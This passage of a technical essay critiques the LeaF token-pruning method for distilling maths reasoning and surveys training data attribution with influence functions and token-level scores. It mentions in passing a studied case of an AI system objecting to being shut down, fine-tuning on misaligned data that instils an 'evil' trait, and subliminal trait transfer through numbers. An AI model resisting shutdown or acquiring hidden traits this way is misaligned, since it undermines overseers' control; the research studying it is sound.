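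Randomly chosen tokens are also usually scattered, so removing them damages a sentence in more places than removing one unbroken run at a time, as LeaF does. A fairer control would delete random *runs* of the same lengths, keep only the shortened problems that both models solve, and use the same number of copies.

Results from LENS, the group's later method for reinforcement learning, give some reason to suspect that the filter is why training on the pruned problems helps. Random pruning did fairly well in the LENS experiments, and Guo and colleagues say that all the pruning methods they compared used the same training set-up. If that set-up included LENS's rule for accepting a deletion, random deletions helped when a filter discarded the bad ones. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

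### Surprising words instead of flagged ones

The second alternative used *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a token is to a model. A single token's perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gave it. Guo and colleagues masked the most surprising tokens in each problem, at the same ratio as LeaF. For this condition, they do state that they used LeaF's data filtering.

Perplexity masking gave modest gains on GSM8K and MATH but did about as badly as random masking on OlympiadBench. So the gradient score beat a method that also trained on shortened, filtered problems. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that it matters which words are removed, and it weakens the explanation that the student benefits only from extra practice on problems it used to fail.

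It doesn't rule out that explanation, because the same filter may keep more examples in one condition than in the other. Numbers are often hard to predict from the text before them, so a perplexity score will tend to pick out the 44 and 58 in Oliver's problem. Removing either makes the problem unsolvable, so the filter would discard the shortened copy. The perplexity condition could therefore have had fewer shortened copies than LeaF, and less training.

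Guo and colleagues conclude that difficult problems require an advanced teacher to guide the choice of tokens. The comparison can't show this because it both replaces the gradient with perplexity and drops the teacher from the scoring. A test of the teacher's contribution would score tokens by the *student's* gradient alone and change nothing else. If that worked equally well, comparing the two models in equations 3 to 5 would be unnecessary, although the filter would still need a teacher.

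Results for all three conditions appear only in a bar chart, again without error margins. A difference of about a point between two bars would be within the noise estimated above.

### One run at a time, or everything at once

Another comparison keeps the gradient score and sets span pruning against collective pruning, which deletes all the flagged tokens together. On MATH-500, the results were:

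| Accuracy in % | Distillation | Collective pruning | Span pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 34.00 | 34.20 | 37.40 |
| Llama 3B | 50.00 | 49.20 | 54.40 |

Collective pruning is a useful control because it deletes words that the gradient flagged and still doesn't help. With it, the smaller student solved one more problem than with distillation and the larger student solved four fewer, so finding the right words is not enough to improve results.

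Span pruning's advantage, 16 problems for the smaller student and 26 for the larger, may come from more coherent text, as Guo and colleagues suspect. It could also come partly or entirely from more training examples, because only span pruning can add several copies per problem. Choosing one span at random from each problem would help separate these explanations, since both methods would then add one copy.

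Pruning the solutions as well as the problems raises the same difficulty. It increased average mathematics accuracy by a further 0.3, 1.3 and 0.5 points for the three students, though it slightly lowered the OlympiadBench scores of the smallest student and the Qwen student. Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing a different kind of distracting pattern from the solutions, but splitting a solution into segments also creates new training examples. Three segments did about as well as two, which is weak evidence against the idea that more examples are always better, unless the benefit had already levelled off.

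### Thresholds chosen on the test

Guo and colleagues tried several flagging thresholds with the Llama students. When they pruned only the problems, the best threshold was 0.10 for the one-billion-weight student and 0.05 for the three-billion-weight student. When they included solutions, the best thresholds were 0.15 and 0.10, respectively.

They say they set the threshold by statistical analysis on a validation set, which is good practice. But the charts in their sensitivity analysis show average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, the same tests that supply the main results. If they used these charts to pick the thresholds, the reported gains are somewhat too high. Suppose four thresholds are equally good, and their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The best of the four will look, on average, about 0.7 points better than it is. Distillation has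 no threshold to tune, so it gets no such advantage.

Using MATH-500 to choose between span and collective pruning carries a similar risk, because MATH is one of the three tests in the main mathematics results.

Guo and colleagues infer from the thresholds that smaller models are more easily distracted and benefit from more deletion. Both comparisons support this, but each is a difference of 0.05 between two students. The LENS paper reports a similar pattern for Qwen students with three and seven billion weights, where the smaller one did best with a higher share of deleted tokens. Agreement between the two methods makes the pattern more credible, but it has other possible explanations. For example, a weaker student may fail more problems and so gain more from any extra practice.

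LENS also illustrates how much a single setting can matter. It prunes a prompt only if the model's success rate on it is below some limit, and the paper compares four limits for the three-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Success rate below which LENS prunes | Average accuracy in % |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33.33 |
| 25% | 32.90 |
| 37.5% | 32.39 |
| 50% | 33.43 |

There is no steady trend, and the range is about one point. LENS's advantage over giving the model extra attempts without deleting anything was also about one point, and that comparison used the best of the four limits. With the limit at 37.5%, LENS's average would have been 0.03 points below that of extra attempts and 0.25 points above that of random pruning. So the evidence that LENS picks better words than chance is weaker than its main comparison suggests, and the same could be true of LeaF.

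### Does the trained student ignore distracting words?

LeaF is meant to teach the student to ignore distracting words, but better test scores don't show that the student has learned to do this. For that claim, Guo and colleagues rely on a case study. They gave two versions of the three-billion-parameter student a MATH problem about a polynomial whose roots must all be real, and compared how strongly each attended to the words of the problem.

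The LeaF student paid more attention to "real number", "all" and "are real". It found that −1 is a root, then applied the discriminant, which determines whether a quadratic has real roots, to the remaining factor. The student trained by ordinary distillation used the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means on numbers that might be negative, where it doesn't hold, and got a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' conference slides use a different problem, in which the LeaF student attends more to "multiple" and "5".

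These examples show what the intended effect would look like, but they are weak evidence that it is common, because one can nearly always find a problem that the better of two models solves while attending to sensible words. The abstract says that LeaF "effectively suppresses attention to confounding tokens", but the case study gives no average over many problems, and it emphasizes useful words that get more attention, which doesn't show that harmful words get less. Attention weights also don't establish what the answer depended on. The student might have attended to "all" because it was already on the way to a correct solution.

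A more direct test would use GSM-Symbolic's problems with added clauses, which come with versions that lack the clause. Unlike the six benchmarks, these problems contain distractors at known positions. One could give both versions to a student trained with LeaF and to one trained by distillation, and compare how much accuracy each loses when the clause is present. If LeaF teaches students to ignore irrelevant remarks, its student should lose less. If both lose the same amount, LeaF has made its student better at mathematics in general, perhaps through additional practice. The test requires no new training, since Guo and colleagues already have both students.

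### Other evidence

No one seems to have independently replicated LeaF yet. LENS supports the general idea that deleting a few words can help training, but it comes from the same group and doesn't test LeaF's score.

Pru-CoT (Findings of the ACL, 2026) also prunes with a gradient-based score, but it removes reasoning steps from solutions instead of words from problems. A reasoning step can be redundant without being misleading, so if students learn better from the shortened solutions, the reason could be that the solutions are more concise. Such an improvement wouldn't show that gradients can find words that cause errors.

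A replication of LeaF with a small student could settle most of these questions. It would need five conditions: ordinary distillation, unshortened duplicates, deletion of random token spans, deletion of spans chosen by the student's gradient alone, and LeaF. All except ordinary distillation should add the same number of examples from the same failed problems, and the three that delete words should use the same deletion test. If average scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points across training runs, five training runs per condition would give each comparison a standard error of about 0.44 points. That is enough to detect a two-point gain and to tell whether deleting random spans accounts for most of it.

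## Can weight gradients trace an error to the tokens that taught it?

If a student improves after training on shortened problems, we still don't know which tokens had taught it to make mistakes. Those tokens changed the student's weights during earlier training. To find them, we have to work out how each token changed the weights and whether that change made the error more likely. Input gradients don't contain this information, because they measure the effect of changing the input while the weights stay fixed.

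Weight gradients contain some of the information needed to trace an error to the tokens that taught it. Researchers have used them for years in *training data attribution*, the search for the training examples behind a model's behavior. Most of their methods score whole examples, though a few score single tokens.

### From one update to a whole training run

Suppose the student's training data include a workbook solution that subtracts small fruit. In the simplest form of training, a step on this example $z$ moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of its loss:

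$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, \nabla \ell(z; \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $f(\theta)$ be the behavior to explain, such as the log-probability that the student answers 185 to Oliver's problem. For a small step, $f$ changes by its slope times the step:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z; \theta).$$

The dot product is negative when the same change in the weights makes both the workbook's solution and the answer 185 more likely. In that case, the step has taught the student a little of the error.

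TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, adds up such products over a training run. It uses saved copies of the weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and scores the effect of $z$ on a test example $x$ as

$$\sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_k) \cdot \nabla \ell(x; \theta_k).$$

To trace the wrong answer, we set $x$ to Oliver's problem paired with 185. A high score then means training on $z$ made 185 more likely.

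This sum treats every step as if its effect lasted unchanged to the end of training, but later steps can undo earlier ones. The *influence function*, a technique from 1970s statistics, takes this into account for a model trained all the way to its lowest average loss. Let $J$ be the average loss over $N$ examples and $\theta^*$ its minimum. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta(\epsilon)$, the total slope is zero:

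$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z; \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z; \theta^*) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the slope for each weight changes when any weight moves. Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives

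$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z; \theta^*).$$

Removing $z$ from the data corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted effect of removal is $\frac{1}{N} \nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z; \theta^*)$.

A student with only two weights shows what $H^{-1}$ contributes. The student gives each problem a score for subtracting, $s = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the problem contains a phrase like "but five of them" and $x_2$ is 1 if it mentions size. The target $y$ is 1 if the recorded solution subtracts and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(s - y)^2$. The training set has fourteen problems with such a phrase. Ten are about rotten fruit. Nine of those have solutions that subtract, and the question in the tenth is only how many pieces someone picked. The other four problems mention size, and three of them, all from the workbook,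 have solutions that subtract.

Training gives the weights 0.9 and −0.15. Oliver's problem has both features, so its score is 0.75, although the right target is 0. This is how the score changes when one problem is missing from the training set:

| Missing problem | Its gradient | Gradient product | Influence estimate | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size remark, subtracts | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.5 | −0.063 | −0.083 |
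| Size remark, doesn't subtract | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Rotten fruit, doesn't subtract | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient product is larger for the rotten-fruit problem than for the workbook problem. But leaving out the rotten-fruit problem doesn't affect Oliver's score, because retraining raises the first weight by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The influence estimate correctly predicts no change. For the other two problems, the estimate is a quarter too small because it extrapolates from a tiny change in a problem's weighting to its complete removal. This error shrinks as the training set grows.

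A student with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and factors its part of the matrix into smaller matrices. This let them compute influence in models with up to 52 billion weights, though only for one type of layer and a fraction of the training text.

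They also compared EK-FAC with plain gradient products on a model with 810 million weights, using each method to rank 100,000 training passages by their influence on the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index". With EK-FAC, 36 of the top 50 passages contained one of the sentence's key terms, compared with 10 for gradient products. Shared words don't prove influence, but a list of passages about other subjects is probably wrong.

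### A token as target and as context

A token in a training text is both a target, which the model has to predict from the tokens before it, and context for predicting the tokens after it. If the workbook's solution contains "88 − 5 = 83", the minus sign is a target that teaches the student to subtract, and the word "smaller" in the problem is context that teaches the student *when* to subtract.

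Grosse and colleagues derive a separate score for each role. Both start by moving the weights slightly in the direction $v = H^{-1} \nabla f$, to $\theta' = \theta + \alpha v$ for a small $\alpha$, which makes the behavior $f$ more likely. (In practice, they replace $H$ with an approximation that is safe to invert.) A token's score as a target is the change in its own log-probability:

$$\text{target}_t \approx \frac{\log p_{\theta'}(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) - \log p_{\theta}(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})}{\alpha}.$$

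Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the nudge towards 185 raises the probability of the workbook's minus sign from 0.50 to 0.51. The minus sign's score is then $\log(0.51/0.50)/0.01$, or about 2. If moving the student towards the error makes the minus sign easier to predict, then learning to predict the minus sign also moves the student towards the error. Scoring every token in the text takes two forward passes, one with each set of weights.

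For the context role, they scale a token's embedding $e_i$ by $1 + \epsilon$ and ask how this would change the text's effect on $f$. The calculation uses

$$c_i(\theta) = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(z)}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{context}_i \approx \frac{c_i(\theta') - c_i(\theta)}{\alpha},$$

and takes two backward passes for the whole text. The quantity $c_i$ is gradient times input, the linear estimate of how much a token matters to a fixed model. What the token teaches as context depends on how $c_i$ *changes* when the weights move towards the error. A word can therefore have a large input gradient and no teaching effect, if its gradient would be just as large after the nudge.

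LeaF also subtracts one model's input gradients from another's, but its teacher's weights differ from the student's in every respect, whereas a slightly changed copy of the student would differ only a little. The difference in gradients therefore doesn't isolate what any training text taught.

A token can serve as a target and as context, so leaving it out of training can mean removing either role. Distillation on worked solutions normally computes the loss only on the solution, so the words of the problem affect training only as context. Dropping the minus sign from the loss removes it as a target but keeps it as context for later tokens. Deleting "smaller" from the problem removes it as context.

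The evidence for these scores is thin. For the sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", Grosse and colleagues show a training passage in which the context score is highest for "water" and the target score is highest for "hydrogen". A simpler method, which credits each position with the part of the weight update computed there, highlights "of" instead. A second example, about an AI system that objects to being shut down, looks similar. Both results are plausible, but they are based on looking at coloured text, not on retraining without the highlighted words.

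### Choosing the error to trace

If $f$ is the log-probability of "185", the highest-scoring training examples may just teach the student to give three-digit answers, which would make "190" more likely too. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) avoids this by subtracting an example's influence on a corrected output from its influence on the wrong one. In Oliver's case, $f$ becomes $\log p(185 \mid X) - \log p(190 \mid X)$, and the effect of training on three-digit answers in general mostly cancels out.

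They also replaced the gradient products. Starting from the trained model, they train one copy for a few steps on corrected outputs and another on the wrong ones, then compare the loss of each training example $z$ under the two copies:

$$S(z) = \ell(z; \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(z; \theta_{\text{wrong}}).$$

An example scores high if unlearning the error makes that example harder for the model to predict. Finally, they train a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to look for more errors of the same kind.

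To test this, they planted errors in a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They replaced "England" with "China" in 2,383 summaries, about 1.2% of the data, and made similar swaps for three other places. The method had a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means ranking every planted error above all the clean examples. The existing gradient and embedding methods they tested did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search.

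Ladhak and colleagues then removed suspect examples from two real datasets and retrained. On *New York Times* summaries, the retrained model invented 70% fewer names, compared with 20% fewer for the strongest alternative method. On restaurant descriptions, errors of meaning fell by 55%, compared with 16%. The models were versions of BART, small by today's standards and trained for a single task, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. But the experiment did show that the removed examples, as a set, had contributed to the errors, because a model trained without them made fewer.

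Sometimes the error is a habit that appears across many problems. A student that subtracts irrelevant numbers will do it in problems about kiwis, loaves and buses, and a search based on Oliver's problem alone may mostly return examples about fruit. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) sets $f$ to the activity of a direction inside the model that represents a trait, such as "evil". The researchers fine-tuned models on datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned, for instance with bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining weakened the trait, while keeping only those examples strengthened it. For subtraction errors, averaging $f$ over many problems with irrelevant numbers would serve a similar purpose without requiring anyone to find such a direction.

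### Scores for parts of an example

In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) looked for the training labels that caused a particular mistake. Their models label each word of a text, for example as part of a person's name or a place name. They define a label's exact influence by retraining with that label hidden, averaging over all the labels it might have had. The word stays in the text, so only its role as a target disappears.

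They checked the estimate on a simple linear model with 1,000 training texts. They took 20 mislabelled words, collected the 20 training labels with the largest estimated influence on each, and retrained without each of these 400 labels in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.89. This is one of the few token-level tests against real retraining, but it doesn't cover the full-size model, where retraining hundreds of times would have taken too much computation. For that model, they also used gradients from the last layer only and left out the Hessian.

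In the full-size model's training data, 10% of the texts contained a planted misleading marker, which taught the model to label the next word as a person. When the model made this mistake on new text, the training label with the highest score was always next to a marker. When whole examples were scored instead, the top one contained a marker only 26.3% of the time. However, searching for the training words with the most similar internal representations also found the markers without using gradients.

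Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, score the tokens of ordinary text. Their method, DABGO, starts with two copies of a model. It takes ten gradient steps on one copy to make a generated text more likely, and ten on the other to make it less likely. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities in the two updated copies. This is close to Grosse and colleagues' target score, with larger steps in both directions. Unlike that score, but like LeaF's, it discards the sign.

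DABGO finds influential passages. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts, had it generate sentences, and then took one more training step on the ten passages each method ranked highest. This changed the probability of the generated sentence by an average of 77.7% with DABGO and 57.0% with BM25. TrackStar, which uses gradient products, changed it by 8.9%, compared with 8.8% for random passages, but they had left out part of TrackStar's Hessian correction. They also retrained a model on literary prose without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for four generated texts, and removing DABGO's choices raised the loss the most. They didn't retrain without individual tokens, and they acknowledge that the causal role of the highlighted tokens is unverified.

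### Where the estimates go wrong

The derivation of the influence function assumes that there is a single minimum and that the model has reached it, but large networks satisfy neither condition. Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones. Bae and colleagues (2022) split the error into five parts and, as Grosse and colleagues report, found that three of them dominated, all caused by those two failed assumptions. A poor approximation of the Hessian matters less, so better numerical methods can't remove most of the error.

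Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions answer a different question from the one people ask. They approximate the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i D\big(h_i(\theta), h_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon\, \ell(z; \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the trained weights, $h_i$ is the model's output on training example $i$, and $D$ measures how far that output has moved. In words, this changes the loss on $z$ while keeping the model's other predictions and its weights close to where they are. It describes a small adjustment to the finished student, and a student that had never seen the workbook could have ended up somewhere else entirely.

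The validation of EK-FAC has the same problem. Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with answers to the adjusted question and left open how well that question reflects actual training. They expect their method to miss changes that require several layers to develop together. They also consider fine-tuning, which LeaF uses to train its students, harder to analyze than initial training, because many different weights fit the fine-tuning data and the optimizer affects which ones training reaches.

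*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested influence functions directly on language models and found that they also performed poorly there in most settings. It attributes this to errors in approximating the Hessian, incomplete training, and the definition of influence functions itself, because a change in weights needn't produce a matching change in behavior. Kowal and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that very large influence scores can accompany negligible changes in a model's behavior.

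*Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) partly corrects for incomplete training by averaging an example's score over several stages of training and subtracting its score in the model before fine-tuning. The correction is needed because a student already inclined to subtract small fruit before fine-tuning will produce misleading scores for the fine-tuning data. On summaries with planted errors, the method outperformed TracIn, BM25 and Ladhak and colleagues' method. Its average AUC was 91.64%, meaning a random planted error outranked a random clean example about 92% of the time. This shows that the scores can detect known errors, but not that they can predict what retraining would do.

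### Similar answers or similar lessons

Gradients can also match because two answers have the same format. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the answers from five benchmarks, ranging from grade-school mathematics to trivia, in seven formats. These included true or false, a choice from A to D, and JSON, a notation for structured data. They then compared the weight gradients of examples from the resulting 35 datasets.

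They measured the cosine between gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and corrected it for noise within each dataset. For example, if gradients within each of two datasets have an average cosine of 0.25 and gradients across them have 0.1, the corrected value is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with similar answer formats, but about 0 between versions of the same questions with different kinds of answer. The pattern held in four families of models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early in training onwards.

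They also looked at the data that LESS, an earlier gradient-based method, had selected for three target benchmarks. For a benchmark with lettered answers, LESS picked examples with lettered answers 3.7 times as often as random selection from the pool would have. Even so, these examples made up only about 3% of the selection, because they were only 0.9% of the pool.

Gradient similarity may still correctly predict the effect of a training step, since training on one lettered answer may really make other lettered answers more likely. Kim and colleagues say that they reject the *interpretation* of gradient similarity as shared skill, and that data in a matching format often does improve benchmark scores. But tracing errors depends on that interpretation. A search for the source of "185" could return problems with short numerical answers, whether or not any of their solutions subtracts something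 it shouldn't. Contrasting 185 with 190 should help, because the two answers have the same format. Kim and colleagues didn't test contrastive scores or written-out reasoning, and they did no retraining.

### Tokens that teach together

In the two-weight example, three workbook problems taught the student to subtract small fruit. The influence estimates for removing each one add up to −0.19. Removing all three lowers Oliver's score from 0.75 to 0, because the only remaining problem with a size remark doesn't subtract. Adding up the individual estimates therefore underestimates the group's effect by a factor of four, and a real corpus could repeat the same lesson thousands of times.

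A token's value can also depend on which other tokens remain. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, give the example of a problem that states $x = 3$. That fact matters for training if the loss covers the step $x^2 = 9$, but much less if the loss covers only a later step about $y$. When they dropped part of the solution from the loss, the ranking of the problem's words by usefulness changed, and it changed more when they dropped more. The ranking of solution tokens also depended on which words of the problem remained.

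Their method, BRIDGE, scores each solution token by how well its weight gradient aligns with the gradient on a separate validation set. It uses the model's attention to pass these scores back to the words of the problem. It then alternates between selecting problem words and selecting solution tokens, updating each set of scores after the other selection changes. On MATH, this beat selecting the two independently by 0.34 points when 90% of the tokens were kept and 1.66 points when 50% were kept. These comparisons seem to rest on single training runs. BRIDGE's accuracy varies by about half a point between runs, so the smaller gain could easily be noise.

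The individual training effects of the words LeaF flags therefore might not add up to the effect of deleting those words together. The same is true within a single prompt, where duplicate cues can hide each other's effects, but in training the duplicates can be in different documents.

### Differentiating the training run itself

It is possible to avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum. A training run is a long calculation, and one can differentiate its result with respect to the weight $w_i$ that each example has in the loss. For training that uses every example at each of $T$ steps, repeated use of the chain rule gives

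$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_T)}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \Big[ (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1}) \Big] \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_s$ is the Hessian at step $s$. The product in brackets tracks what later steps do to an earlier push. TracIn drops it. For a model that has settled at a minimum, summing these products over many steps gives the $H^{-1}$ of the influence function.

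*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this derivative exactly for the particular training run that produced the model. It reports nearly optimal predictions of how adding or removing training data changes a model's output, whereas earlier methods' estimates often correlated only weakly with the actual changes. This is the best answer so far to the complaint that influence estimates don't match retraining. It suggests that much of the mismatch came from the approximations, and that a derivative can predict the effect of removing a modest amount of data.

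The method requires a backward pass through the entire training run, which involves storing or recomputing the weights at every step and takes at least as much computation as training did. Each new choice of $f$ needs another pass, so explaining 100 errors one by one would take 100 passes, while explaining their average takes one. The method also needs an exact record of the run, including the order of the examples.

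In principle, each token's loss could have its own weight, so that a single pass would score every token as a target. The scores would still be derivatives, so they wouldn't reliably predict the effect of removing thousands of copies of a lesson. They would also apply to only one run, and a run with another random seed might have learned the same error from other tokens.

### Retraining without the suspected tokens

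The linear datamodeling score is a common way to check attribution scores against retraining. An experimenter trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and records $f$ each time. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. If four subsets rank 1, 3, 2, 4 by prediction and 1, 2, 3, 4 by result, the correlation is 0.8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted this score to the tokens of a prompt.

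The same procedure works for tokens if each run leaves a random set of token positions out of the loss. This test measures whether scores are accurate overall. A method could do well on it while missing the few tokens behind one rare error, so a claim about particular tokens requires testing those tokens.

To run that test on the workbook, the experimenter would train several students from the same starting weights on the same solutions. One group would train with the suspected minus signs left out of the loss, a second with an equal number of other tokens left out, and a third with every token included. The tokens left out for the second group should closely resemble the suspected ones. Leaving *any* minus signs out of the loss probably makes a student subtract less, so this control should leave out minus signs from problems that don't mention size. If the suspected token is "smaller", the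 experimenter would replace it with a neutral word in the training problems and, as a control, make the same number of neutral replacements elsewhere.

All the students would then attempt new problems like Oliver's, along with problems about rotten fruit, where subtraction is correct. If the suspected tokens taught the error, leaving them out should reduce wrong subtractions more than the control does, without reducing correct ones. Suppose leaving them out cuts the error rate from 40% to 30%, and error rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs per group, the difference would have a standard error of 1.9 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point drop.

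This is practical for fine-tuning a small student. It can't be done for errors that LeaF's Llama students learned in their original training, because Meta hasn't published that data. A researcher could instead use a model with public training data, or add misleading text to the training data and test whether a method finds it.

BRIDGE provides some retraining evidence that weight gradients can pick out tokens that matter. Wu and colleagues kept 75% of the tokens on each side and trained with three random seeds:

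| MATH accuracy in % | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 16.66 | 22.92 | 49.44 |
| Random selection | 11.27 | 18.03 | 45.83 |
| BRIDGE | 15.96 | 24.08 | 50.40 |

BRIDGE beats random selection by 4.6 to 6.1 points, far more than the variation between seeds. Some of that gap may come from other features of the method, which always keeps the final-answer tokens and favors complete reasoning steps. Random deletion can also make a problem unsolvable. BRIDGE is designed to select tokens that help the student learn, so the experiment doesn't show that the same gradients can find tokens that taught an error.

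The clearest case of retraining without chosen tokens comes from research on *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher model that likes owls comes to like owls too. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced this to a small set of *divergence tokens*, the positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the loss, most of the transfer disappeared.

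That is a training effect of tokens rather than whole examples. The tokens stayed in the text as context, so the effect came from their role as targets. This was a favourable case because the trait came from a known teacher and was fragile. Even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. A habit of subtracting irrelevant numbers, learned from many sources over a long training run, would probably be harder to remove.

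Schrodi and colleagues found these tokens by comparing models' predictions, without using weight gradients. Their teachers differ specifically in the trait under study, unlike LeaF's student and teacher. A similar experiment for Oliver's error would train one teacher with the workbook and another without it, then have the first teacher write solutions for a new student. The suspect tokens would be those in the solutions where the second teacher would have written a different token.
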